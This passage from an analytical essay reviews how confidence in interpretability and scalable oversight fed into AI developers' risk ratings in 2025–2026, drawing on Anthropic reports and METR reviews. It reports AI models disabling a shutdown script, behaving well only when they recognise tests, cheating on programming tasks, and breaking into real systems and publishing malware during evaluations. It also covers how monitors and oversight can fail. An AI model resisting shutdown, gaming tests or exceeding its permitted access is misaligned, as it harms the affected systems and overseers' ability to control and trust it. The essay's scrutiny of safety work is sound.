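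Nanda agreed that outward behaviour is weak evidence, but objected that people who make this argument hold interpretability to a lower standard. Interpretability tools make errors and miss things. Progress is hard to measure because nobody has a known correct account of what happens inside a model to compare results against. Models seem to contain a long tail of messy rules of thumb alongside some clean structure, and an advanced model might learn to arrange its computations so that researchers cannot interpret them with these tools.

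The most important difficulty for release decisions is proving that a model is not deceptive. Researchers who find a mechanism for deception can test it by switching it off and seeing what changes, but if they find none, they may have missed it. Nanda asked how much of a model one would need to understand to rule deception out, and whether 90%, 99% or 99.99% would be enough. He was more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but thought that a failure to show it "tells us little".

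He tentatively suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome. The formula for clean tests shows how demanding that standard is. If there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden problem, a clean result from a test that catches 90% of such problems lowers that chance to 1.1%. A clean result from a test that catches 99.9% lowers it to about 0.01%, a hundred times smaller. A proponent can therefore be right that a tool catches 90% of problems and still be badly wrong about what a clean result justifies.

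One reader suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could get around the problem by running only that part, leaving out anything hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations fall far short of this, accounting for perhaps 20% to 50% of the small pieces of a model that they address. Nanda mainly worried that such complete understanding might not be achievable, but he also doubted that a 99.9% account made up of countless small rules would be safe against a superintelligent system.

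Despite these problems, he concluded that interpretability could still be one layer of protection among several, since even a weak tool is useful if it fails in different places from the others. He was just as pessimistic about tests of outward behaviour as a safeguard against superintelligence. He was also not very confident in his forecast, because he could not predict what large numbers of AI systems doing interpretability research might discover. In July he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that he now saw interpretability as one useful tool among others. The interview's summary suggests that catching 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time could be enough to "muddle through" if other techniques fill the gaps.

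### DeepMind's change of direction

In December 2025 the team went further, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely and would work on nearer problems where it could check its progress. One reason was disappointment with what the ambitious approach had achieved at DeepMind and elsewhere. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviour that now matters, such as large models working on long tasks in complicated environments.

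The team's account of its mistakes helps explain how confidence can become inflated. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged progress by how accurately they could reproduce a model's activity with few patterns. The scores kept improving, but nobody could say how much a smaller error mattered or how small it had to be for the tool to be useful. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team learned far more from trying the tools on practical tasks, and in its first six months of work learned little about whether its original hope was right.

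The new approach requires each project to have a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the real aim. For example, one group of researchers gives a model a secret goal and another group tries to discover it. The team also tells researchers to try the simplest technique first. When the team investigated why Google's Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, they found the cause just by reading the model's written reasoning. The instructions were unclear, and once the researchers specified that shutting down took priority over finishing the task, the model always complied.

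The team acknowledges that proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that only detects when a model is thinking "I should lie now" could score very well on a test and still miss strategic deception entirely.

The strongest success in the team's account came from Anthropic. On its existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it noticed one. Jack Lindsey's interpretability team found the pattern of activity associated with this recognition and subtracted it, after which the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. This showed that the 0% result was falsely reassuring, and so raised the apparent risk. The interpretability technique was simple, and sparse autoencoders failed to beat it.

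Readers disagreed about the change of direction. One, who had deliberately left interpretability off a 2021 list of open safety problems, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed the field's reverence for a few leading figures. Another thought Nanda's team was overcorrecting. This reader argued that important scientific discoveries often come from curiosity with no plan for using them, and that much of the safety field had stopped even trying to solve alignment. The team conceded that ambitious work might yet succeed and that some researchers should continue with it, but thought too many people were doing it.

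### Were neurons readable all along?

Within a year, part of the pessimism began to look excessive. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped discover the example that made the idea famous, a circuit in an image model in which a car detector seemed to be spread across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata re-examined the circuit and found that no later part of the network recovers the car information from those neurons, so the network was not storing it there.

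Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. By contrast, in 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The new estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on what one counts as a single job and how much weak activity one ignores. Cammarata calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

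Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a compatible result by a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron responds to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the Bible, which seem unrelated. In both cases, it adds the name John, for the program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

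*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion study to Cammarata's essay, tested whether the descriptions of neurons were good enough to make predictions. AI agents wrote a short description of what a neuron does, and another model used only that description to judge whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. It was right 95% of the time. The study also found that a model can do without most of its neurons at any given moment. Switching off the weakest 92% of activity in the part of the model studied raised the standard measure of prediction error by only 2.9%.

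That last result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models and found that, for each word or word fragment, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. So even if nearly every neuron has a clear meaning, a person trying to follow what a frontier model is doing would have more neurons to interpret as models grow. Whether that is a serious obstacle depends on how much of the interpreting AI systems can do.

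More readable neurons have not yet made detection of harmful text much better. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, individual neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is much the same result that disappointed DeepMind. However, neurons need no labelled examples, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that other researchers had trained into models. They also helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. That finding, like the one about Sonnet 4.5, is a reason to trust a safeguard less.

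Proponents in 2024 were too optimistic about one tool, partly because they were too pessimistic about what it was meant to replace. Someone who became much more pessimistic about interpretability as a whole in December 2025 would have had reason to reverse part of that change by November 2026.

### Where the 2027 goal stands

There is no agreed way to test whether Anthropic has met its goal. Measuring "most model problems" would require a list of all the problems, and nobody has one. The deadline is also ambiguous, because "by 2027" could mean before the year begins, which is less than a month away, or before it ends.

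The company's interpretability team has changed course much as DeepMind's did. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that the team had historically aimed to fully understand how models work, but over the past year had shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that Claude and other AI systems have done things their developers did not want, including attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. The team now puts considerable effort into working out afterwards what the model was "thinking". Another is that reading a model's written reasoning may soon reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring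 than an earlier model's. In Lindsey's view, this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that read a model's internal activity directly.

A team that still needs to improve and evaluate its monitoring tools probably can't yet detect most problems reliably. It will almost certainly miss the goal on the strict reading of the date, and success looks doubtful even on the generous one. But a team can stop pursuing full understanding and still pursue the goal, just as a doctor can detect many diseases without a complete theory of the body. Working on detection directly may get it there sooner. The work could also go better in 2027 than it did in 2026 if neurons turn out to be as readable as Cammarata thinks.

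### Scalable oversight: a plan to hand over the research

Jan Leike made the best-known case for optimism about scalable oversight in December 2022, when he led alignment research at OpenAI. He argued that people only had to build and align a system that could do alignment research faster and better than they could, and then check its work. They wouldn't have to solve the alignment of superintelligent systems themselves. He thought the checking would be manageable because evaluating work is generally easier than producing it.

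In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. It called the goal very ambitious and did not guarantee success. Less than a year later both leaders had left and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Leike said the company had put products ahead of safety.

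The end of the team is little evidence about whether the technical forecast was sound, because the work was never finished. But the four-year timeline was based on the assumption that the company would keep supporting the work.

#### Weaker judges and stronger systems

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (April 2025), a group at MIT tried to measure how well oversight works as the gap in ability grows. The group included Joshua Engels and Subhash Kantamneni, who were among the researchers who had hoped sparse autoencoders would succeed. It treated oversight as a contest between a weaker model that supervises and a stronger one that tries to get past it, and rated both with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. The models played four games. One was the party game Mafia, in which players try to identify the liars among them. In the others, the overseer judged a debate, looked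 for a flaw that the stronger model had hidden in a program, or supervised that model in a simulated war.

They then calculated how well a chain of overseers would do, with each model supervising a slightly stronger one. With a total gap of 400 Elo points, at which the stronger of two chess players would expect to take about 91% of the points, the best chain succeeded at these rates:

| Game | Oversight succeeds | Remaining risk after a clean check, starting from 10% |
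|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 5.1% |
| Mafia | 13.5% | 8.8% |
| Hidden flaw in code | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| War game | 9.4% | 9.1% |

The last column is an illustration that treats the success rate as the sensitivity of a test with no false alarms. Under that assumption, a check that finds no problem halves the risk in the debate game and hardly changes it in the other three.

The rates fall further as the system under supervision gets stronger. A smaller capability gap would give better results, so a developer that always has a trustworthy model nearly as capable as the new one is in a much better position than these figures suggest. Success in a party game may also be a poor guide to success in checking research. Still, the differences between the games weaken the general claim that evaluating is easier than producing, which seems fairly true of debates and much less true of finding a flaw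 that a more capable programmer has hidden on purpose.

#### Automated alignment researchers

Leike's larger hope, that AI systems could do alignment research, has fared better. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic reported that AI agents working as alignment researchers had reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

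This is a striking result for a forecast less than four years old, but it leaves open whether people can check the research that AI systems produce. The researchers had chosen failures that were already well understood and could be scored, so anyone could see which method worked best. A proposal for keeping a much more capable model honest has no such score, so somebody has to judge whether it is any good. The experiment therefore supports the first half of Leike's plan, in which AI systems produce the research, much more than the second half, in which people can tell good research from bad. Small open models are also less able than frontier models to recognise a test or hide what they are doing.

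#### Two colleagues who disagree

By then Leike had moved to Anthropic. His colleague there, Evan Hubinger, argued in November 2025 that alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem. In January 2026, Leike replied in effect that it is unsolved but increasingly looks solvable.

Hubinger and Leike both thought that current models were fairly well aligned and that more work was needed. They differ over how much today's models reveal about later ones. Hubinger thinks the hard part has hardly begun, because people can still mostly check what models do. He expects trouble once models are too capable for people to check, and once developers train them on long tasks in which gaining power and resources helps them succeed. Leike puts more weight on how well recent models have responded to alignment training, and on his earlier argument that people need only align a system good enough to take over alignment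 research.

Hubinger and Leike both had results from models that people can supervise, and such results cannot settle their disagreement. The incidents of summer 2026, after which Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk, fit Hubinger's expectations somewhat better, while the automated researchers fit Leike's. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists "the technical problems of AI safety are solved" as the first of five measures of the company's success, and Hubinger and Leike, both senior researchers there, would evidently give different estimates of how far away that is.

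### How the forecasts stand

| Forecast or goal | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Detectors built on sparse autoencoders will cope better with unfamiliar prompts than simple probes | Failed by March 2025 |
| Individual neurons are mostly too tangled to study directly | Probably wrong, on the evidence of autumn 2026 |
| Interpretability will reliably detect most model problems by 2027 (set in April 2025) | Undecided, but behind schedule |
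| An "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years (April 2025) | Undecided until at least 2030 |
| Interpretability will not become highly reliable by itself without a major breakthrough (May 2025) | Holding so far |
| AI systems will be able to do useful alignment research (December 2022) | Held for failures that researchers can already measure |
| People will be able to check that research because evaluating is easier than producing | Undecided, with mixed evidence |
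| The core problems of aligning superintelligence solved in four years (July 2023) | The team is gone; the date, July 2027, has not passed |

Proponents were clearly too optimistic about sparse autoencoders, and it took them a year or more of work to find out. The larger forecasts look less accurate about timing than about the science. The trial investigators were also much less accurate about timing than about results. The eight entries cannot establish a general rate of error because they were chosen for their prominence and half of them are still unresolved.

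### Whether the optimists relaxed

Overconfidence in a method counts as spillover only if it also lowers the estimate of total risk. Judging by their public record, the leading proponents mostly seem to have avoided this.

Amodei used his optimism about interpretability to argue for more time to develop it, since his confidence in the method made a delay look more worthwhile. In the essay where he bet on an MRI for AI by 2035, he also warned that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and said it would be basically unacceptable for people to remain wholly ignorant of how they work. He argued that if the United States and its allies stayed ahead of China by restricting exports of advanced chips, they could use a year or two of that lead to get interpretability ready before going further.

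An argument of this kind can still go wrong in a way that resembles spillover, because the delay that seems sufficient depends on the forecast for the method. If such systems arrived in 2026 or 2027, a delay of one or two years would end between 2027 and 2029, before the earliest year in Amodei's range for the MRI. The plan therefore depended on the tool arriving early or the 2027 goal being met. Someone who kept to the planned delay while the research fell behind would proceed without the protection that had justified the plan.

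Amodei has since become more worried, despite any hope he still had for interpretability. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) describes an essay from September in which Amodei called for AI development to slow down, though he had dismissed a 2023 call for a pause as premature. He gave two reasons for the change: AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

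Leike is a similar case. In 2023, while leading the four-year plan at OpenAI, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe between 10% and 90%. Someone who thought the problem was taken care of would give an estimate far below 10%.

Proponents did the most to lower expectations. Nanda's team reported that a technique it had spent much of a year on had failed, and Kantamneni and colleagues published a result they had hoped not to find. Cammarata took back a famous example that he had helped to discover. Critics outside the field had made some of the same points earlier, but the proponents had experimental evidence for them.

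These people may not be typical, though. When Nanda announced his team's change of direction, one reader thanked him and remarked that "most people pivot quietly". If a researcher loses faith in a method and moves on without saying so, people who relied on the researcher's earlier confidence may keep relying on it.

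## How researchers' confidence enters release decisions

A researcher who publicly worries about AI in general may still help write a reassuring assessment of a particular model. To look for signs that optimism about one safety method has influenced such an assessment, one has to trace how a company's staff turn test results, experience and opinion into a rating such as "very low". In 2026, Anthropic published enough of its reasoning for outsiders to follow it and, in several cases, dispute it.

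### From evidence to a rating

Anthropic's February Risk Report covered four threats. For each, staff described how a catastrophe could happen, what the company's models could do and tended to do, and which safeguards were in place. They then gave a rating in words.

| Threat | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model inside an organisation that uses it | Very low but not negligible |
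| AI that automates research and development | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic concluded from these ratings that its work so far had passed a cost-benefit test for society as a whole. The ratings are verbal and have no agreed numerical values. For automated research, Anthropic wrote that the probabilities were hard to assess and that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood.

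Staff have to decide which tests count, how much a clean result proves, and how far several modest reasons add up to a strong one. The last decision is easy to overlook. In August, Anthropic claimed that it was "very unlikely" to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. Each of the four supporting reasons justifies only a weaker conclusion. Experience with earlier models and the *alignment assessment*, the company's collection of tests and investigations of how a model behaves, each suggested "unlikely". Experiments with training processes designed to go wrong and a review of how the company had trained these particular models each suggested "somewhat unlikely".

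Suppose "unlikely" means 15% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and each reason alone would move someone from even odds to its corresponding figure. If the four reasons are independent, together they lower the chance to about 0.6%, or "very unlikely". If they overlap completely, the chance stays at 15%. Staff who treat the reasons as more independent than they are can therefore arrive at too low a rating, even if they don't overrate any single reason.

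### A survey of sixteen staff

Some of the thinnest evidence in the February report concerned automated research, the threat with perhaps the highest stakes. Anthropic's best guess was that this would be the threat most likely to transform the world. Its short argument for a "very low" rating was that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could not yet replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic concluded that the model was therefore far from automating its AI research, and that a catastrophe by this route was very unlikely.

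Ordinary tests could no longer provide much evidence that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 fell short of an entry-level researcher. The model scored at or near the maximum on most of one set of machine-learning tasks. It scored 0.613 on another set, whose designer had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out parity with an entry-level researcher. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey instead, asking 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6, with better tools, could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. They described a model with "raw power" that could not manage ambiguous, week-long tasks or weigh up priorities.

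METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised the survey in detail. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic had given it the survey questions and other unpublished material.

The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and the result would have looked like a unanimous no. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

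METR also thought the survey's framing could have influenced the answers. In the title and opening sentence, the company told staff that it would use the survey to decide whether a higher tier of safety requirements applied. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Even so, five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Three said that a drop-in replacement was likely within three months, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and then counted all 16 as a no. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR saw summaries of these exchanges and found no reason to suspect strong pressure, but it noted that people may feel more pushed towards a low-risk answer in conversation than in a survey. Following up only the high answers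 can also lower the count but never raise it, because nobody asked the other 11 whether they had misread the question.

One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been 15 answers below 50% after follow-up and one missing answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, so it dropped the objection from the updated version of its review.

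METR treated the small sample as a minor issue. It was more concerned that people are bad at judging how AI affects their own work, and especially at judging the upper limits of a model they have barely used.

The most consequential objection is that the argument considered only full automation, which is a separate problem from the survey. AI could speed up AI research enormously without replacing the researchers, for example by writing all the code and running all the experiments while people chose the direction. The same 16 staff had estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by a median of 100%. That doesn't mean research was going twice as fast, but it makes leaving out partial automation odd.

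Later events made this objection look stronger. In September, Anthropic still judged its newest model well below its human researchers in capability. In October, according to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was accelerating research at the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In November, Anthropic decided that its latest model did not cross the company's threshold for this threat, a decision Mowshowitz disputes.

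In August, as Axios reported, Anthropic said it was less confident about its unreleased Model 2 than it had been in earlier risk reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) said that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of its own testing of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a whole field of research.

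The rating must have rested on more than the published evidence. Some of the additional support came from unpublished evidence, which METR found helpful but still not sufficient. Staff also used the model every day and knew its weaknesses in ways a survey could hardly convey. A wish to reach the convenient answer may also have contributed. The survey's wording and the one-sided follow-up are consistent with such a wish, but equally consistent with a busy team whose tests had gone out of date.

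Spillover is a poor explanation here because the staff were confident that the model was weak, rather than that a safety technique was strong. No method's proponents had a stake in the answer, and as far as anyone knows, the rating was not too low.

A correct risk rating is weak evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, an assessor who rates every model's risk "very low" without examining it will be right 99 times out of 100.

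Much of the evidence that persuaded METR, such as months of uneventful public use, became available only after the release. A company deciding whether to release a model does not yet have that evidence. Releasing a model partly to learn how it behaves can be reasonable, but only if earlier evidence shows that severe harm is unlikely.

### How much could the alignment assessment detect?

Confidence in a method matters more directly in Anthropic's separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic argued that its training was relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous goals, and that the alignment assessment had found none. It also argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals and lacked the ability to carry out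 ambitious secret plans.

The survey of 16 staff was also the main evidence for the limits on the model's abilities. Two of the four February ratings therefore depended on the same few answers, so a misleading survey would have weakened both.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) disagrees with the report mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was to misbehaviour. METR expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, in which case good behaviour in them would prove little. It also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. METR had found Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs while measuring its abilities, compared with five for its predecessor, although the procedures differed. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs.

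Cheating on a programming task is much less serious than sabotage, and METR called these failures low in severity. But an assessment that misses small failures may also miss larger ones. If someone puts the chance of a dangerous hidden tendency at 5% before testing, a clean result lowers it to 0.5% if the assessment catches 90% of such tendencies, and to 2.6% if it catches half. People could reasonably call either figure "very low", even though the second is about five times the first.

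METR was "uncertain" about the claim that the model would be unable to hide misaligned goals, and agreed or mostly agreed with the other three claims. It also had reservations about Anthropic's case against three of the eight routes to harm the company had ruled out, because that case relied on the alignment assessment. The three routes were subtly poor work on safety research, tampering with the data used to train later models, and interference in government decisions.

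Overall, METR accepted the rating of "very low but not negligible". In its March summary, METR (2026) added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into real computer systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic did not discover this until August, so nobody knew about it in March. The incident does not refute METR's claim, which was about public use of the finished model with its safeguards on. But like a clean test result, a lack of known incidents is stronger evidence of safety when problems are likely to be detected, and this serious incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

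### Moderate confidence in Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, the model the company withheld from general release in April. Anthropic divided the risk into whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed despite the company's safeguards. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

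Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that the model would not attempt any of the harmful actions it considered. A clean alignment assessment could mean that the model had no unknown dangerous tendencies, that it had hidden them, or that the tests had failed to bring them out. Anthropic thought the first explanation significantly more likely than the other two combined. It then listed six routes to harm and graded its reasons for thinking each posed little risk. Of the 21 reasons, it graded 11 moderate, 10 weak, and none strong.

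The risk rating can still be very low. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model would attempt sabotage, a 25% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5% chance that a success would lead to catastrophe, for a total risk of 0.25%. But one of the reasons given for all six routes is that the model probably lacks harmful tendencies, and the evidence for this comes largely from the same assessment. If the assessment is wrong and the 20% should be 60%, the risk triples on every route at once.

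Interpretability has a small explicit role in this argument. When discussing its earlier models, Anthropic wrote that it was "further reassured" by a "limited amount" of interpretability work. The case for the rating would be almost as strong without that sentence.

A less conspicuous use of the method probably mattered more. Anthropic had to consider whether Mythos Preview behaved well only because it recognised tests. One reason it gave for doubting this was that "realism steering" had not increased worrying behaviour. Realism steering appears to be related to the technique Lindsey's team used to expose hidden misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5, so finding none in Mythos Preview was encouraging, though how encouraging depends on the technique's sensitivity. If a proponent's enthusiasm influenced the April rating, this is a likely place, although Anthropic also used records of real use inside the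 company.

Sound reasoning seems to explain the April risk rating better than optimism does. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, and people who judged risk by alignment alone would have lowered the rating. But Anthropic raised it slightly because the model was more capable and worked more independently. It also disclosed errors in its training, evaluation and security processes, and said that its current standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models.

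### The incidents of summer 2026

In June, Anthropic reported that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. On 25 June, it corrected "low" to "very low" in the system card's summary. On 24 July, it gave Claude Opus 5 the same rating, partly on the grounds that Fable 5 had posed very low risk and Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. Comparing models in this way saves a great deal of work, but any error in the earlier rating carries over to the later one.

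Six days later, the company disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during three cybersecurity evaluations. The incident from January became the fourth. In each case, the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it.

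Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed everything was simulated. In a fuller assessment some weeks later, Anthropic (2026) withdrew that interpretation and said it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Mythos 5 had seen considerable evidence that the systems were real. When researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger evidence, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued its task recklessly. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the task or attempts to evade oversight.

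Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a further case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. This time the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained some signs that it was simulated and others that it was real. When Anthropic built such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic normally runs evaluations like those in the four incidents before it releases a model, so it probably already had the record that would have counted against the June rating.

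Too much trust in pre-release testing explains the June and July ratings better than commercial pressure does, since the staff who gave them apparently did not know about the incidents. But METR had warned them in March by questioning the sensitivity of the alignment assessment. These two ratings come closest to spillover of any in this record, because confidence in a set of tests seems to have kept an estimate lower than it would have been after a more thorough examination. However, the alignment assessment combines many techniques, and outsiders cannot tell whether the people who developed any one of them influenced the rating.

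#### From "very low" to "low"

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low". According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company still thought its eight claims implied very low risk, but chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain.

Adding a margin for flaws in one's own argument is good practice, and Mowshowitz agrees with the resulting rating. But if the alignment assessment missed this behaviour, the incidents should also weaken the claim that severe unknown misalignment is unlikely given that assessment, and everything that depends on that claim. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic several times concedes an objection without changing the conclusion it affects. He also doubts the company's assurance that it would notice if a model were badly misaligned. There had been about 141,000 evaluation runs with possible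 internet access, and the company found the break-ins only when it looked back after a similar attack by OpenAI's agents.

The August report contained another reason to doubt an earlier rating. In February, Anthropic had listed classifiers among the safeguards that kept the risk from known biological weapons very low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in that protection from May 2025 to April 2026. The classifiers may have worked well wherever they were running, but anyone who judged the total risk from test results would have overestimated the protection, because the classifiers were not running on the contractors' chats.

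### Ratings and releases

Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk go back to October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) assessed that summer's models. The ratings are less closely connected to the company's release decisions than one might expect.

| Date | Model | Misalignment risk | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models of summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible | Already public |
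| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Public |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before | Selected partners |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low | Fable public, Mythos restricted |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Very low | Public |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low | Model 2 internal only |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low | Fable public, Mythos restricted |
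| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Low | Fable public, Mythos restricted |

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, whose risk it rated "very low", and released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, whose risk it rated "low". It said it withheld Mythos Preview because of the jump in capabilities. The decision also influenced the rating, because Anthropic excluded routes to harm through outside use from its assessment of a model the public could not use.

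An overconfident researcher who lowered the misalignment rating from "low" to "very low" would therefore probably not have changed any of these releases. The record contains no evidence about the effect of larger errors, because every rating in it is "low" or lower. Confidence in a method could matter a great deal if it turned what should have been a "high" rating into a "low" one.

Anthropic has not released Model 2, but this is only weak evidence of caution. The company told Axios that the model was one of many exploratory versions it routinely trains. Mowshowitz thinks the model may be specialised for internal work, or that Anthropic may consider it too capable or dangerous to release. Anthropic's staff use it heavily, and most of the routes to harm that the company lists involve use inside an AI company.

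That summer, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. In February, Anthropic's numerical test could no longer rule out parity with an entry-level researcher, so the company used a survey to rule it out instead. The threats differ, and Anthropic had other grounds for its conclusion, but OpenAI's response leaves less room for a hopeful interpretation of missing evidence.

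Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming resembles Anthropic's February argument more closely, since it also infers safety from what a model cannot yet do. Its overlapping tests play a similar role to the answers from the 16 staff, which supported two of Anthropic's ratings. Arguments from inability work only for a limited time, because each new model weakens them. To keep its rating, a company must then rely more on evidence that the model has good aims or that safeguards will hold, so confidence in safety methods has more influence over the result.

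Comparing companies remains difficult because developers describe different threats in different terms. METR tried to get around this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a single pilot assessment of misalignment risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month.

Commercial pressure is hard to detect in ratings that never prevented a sale. Raising the rating in August was embarrassing for Anthropic, and a company that cared only about appearances would have left it alone. But Anthropic released its next Fable model about two weeks later, so the change seems to have done it little harm. A stronger test of Anthropic's independence from commercial pressure would be a rating that required it to withhold a finished product that customers wanted.

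## How research claims become public assurances

A developer's risk report has a small and fairly expert readership, and outside organisations such as METR check parts of it. Most politicians hear about safety research from news stories, briefings and lobbyists, and a claim can change a lot before it reaches them. In 2023 the US president, the US Senate and the UK Parliament received a version of a claim about interpretability that hardly any researcher in the field would have accepted.

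### The black-box claim

People often call AI models *black boxes* because nobody can follow the reasoning that leads from a question to an answer. In early November 2023, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told him in a letter that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", but did not name the advancements. The firm later repeated the sentence in written evidence to a UK House of Lords inquiry into large language models. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* quotes the full sentence from the letter. It is a page in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign against building superintelligence.

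Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, repeated the claim at a Senate forum on 6 December. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023) changed a few words, writing that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem".

Casado's case depended on that sentence. He was arguing against restrictions on open-source AI because when programmers publish their code, thousands of people can read it and find the flaws. But a company that releases an open model mainly publishes billions of unlabelled numbers, which people can download but can't read the way programmers read code. Public scrutiny can make models safe in the way Casado described only if researchers have solved interpretability.

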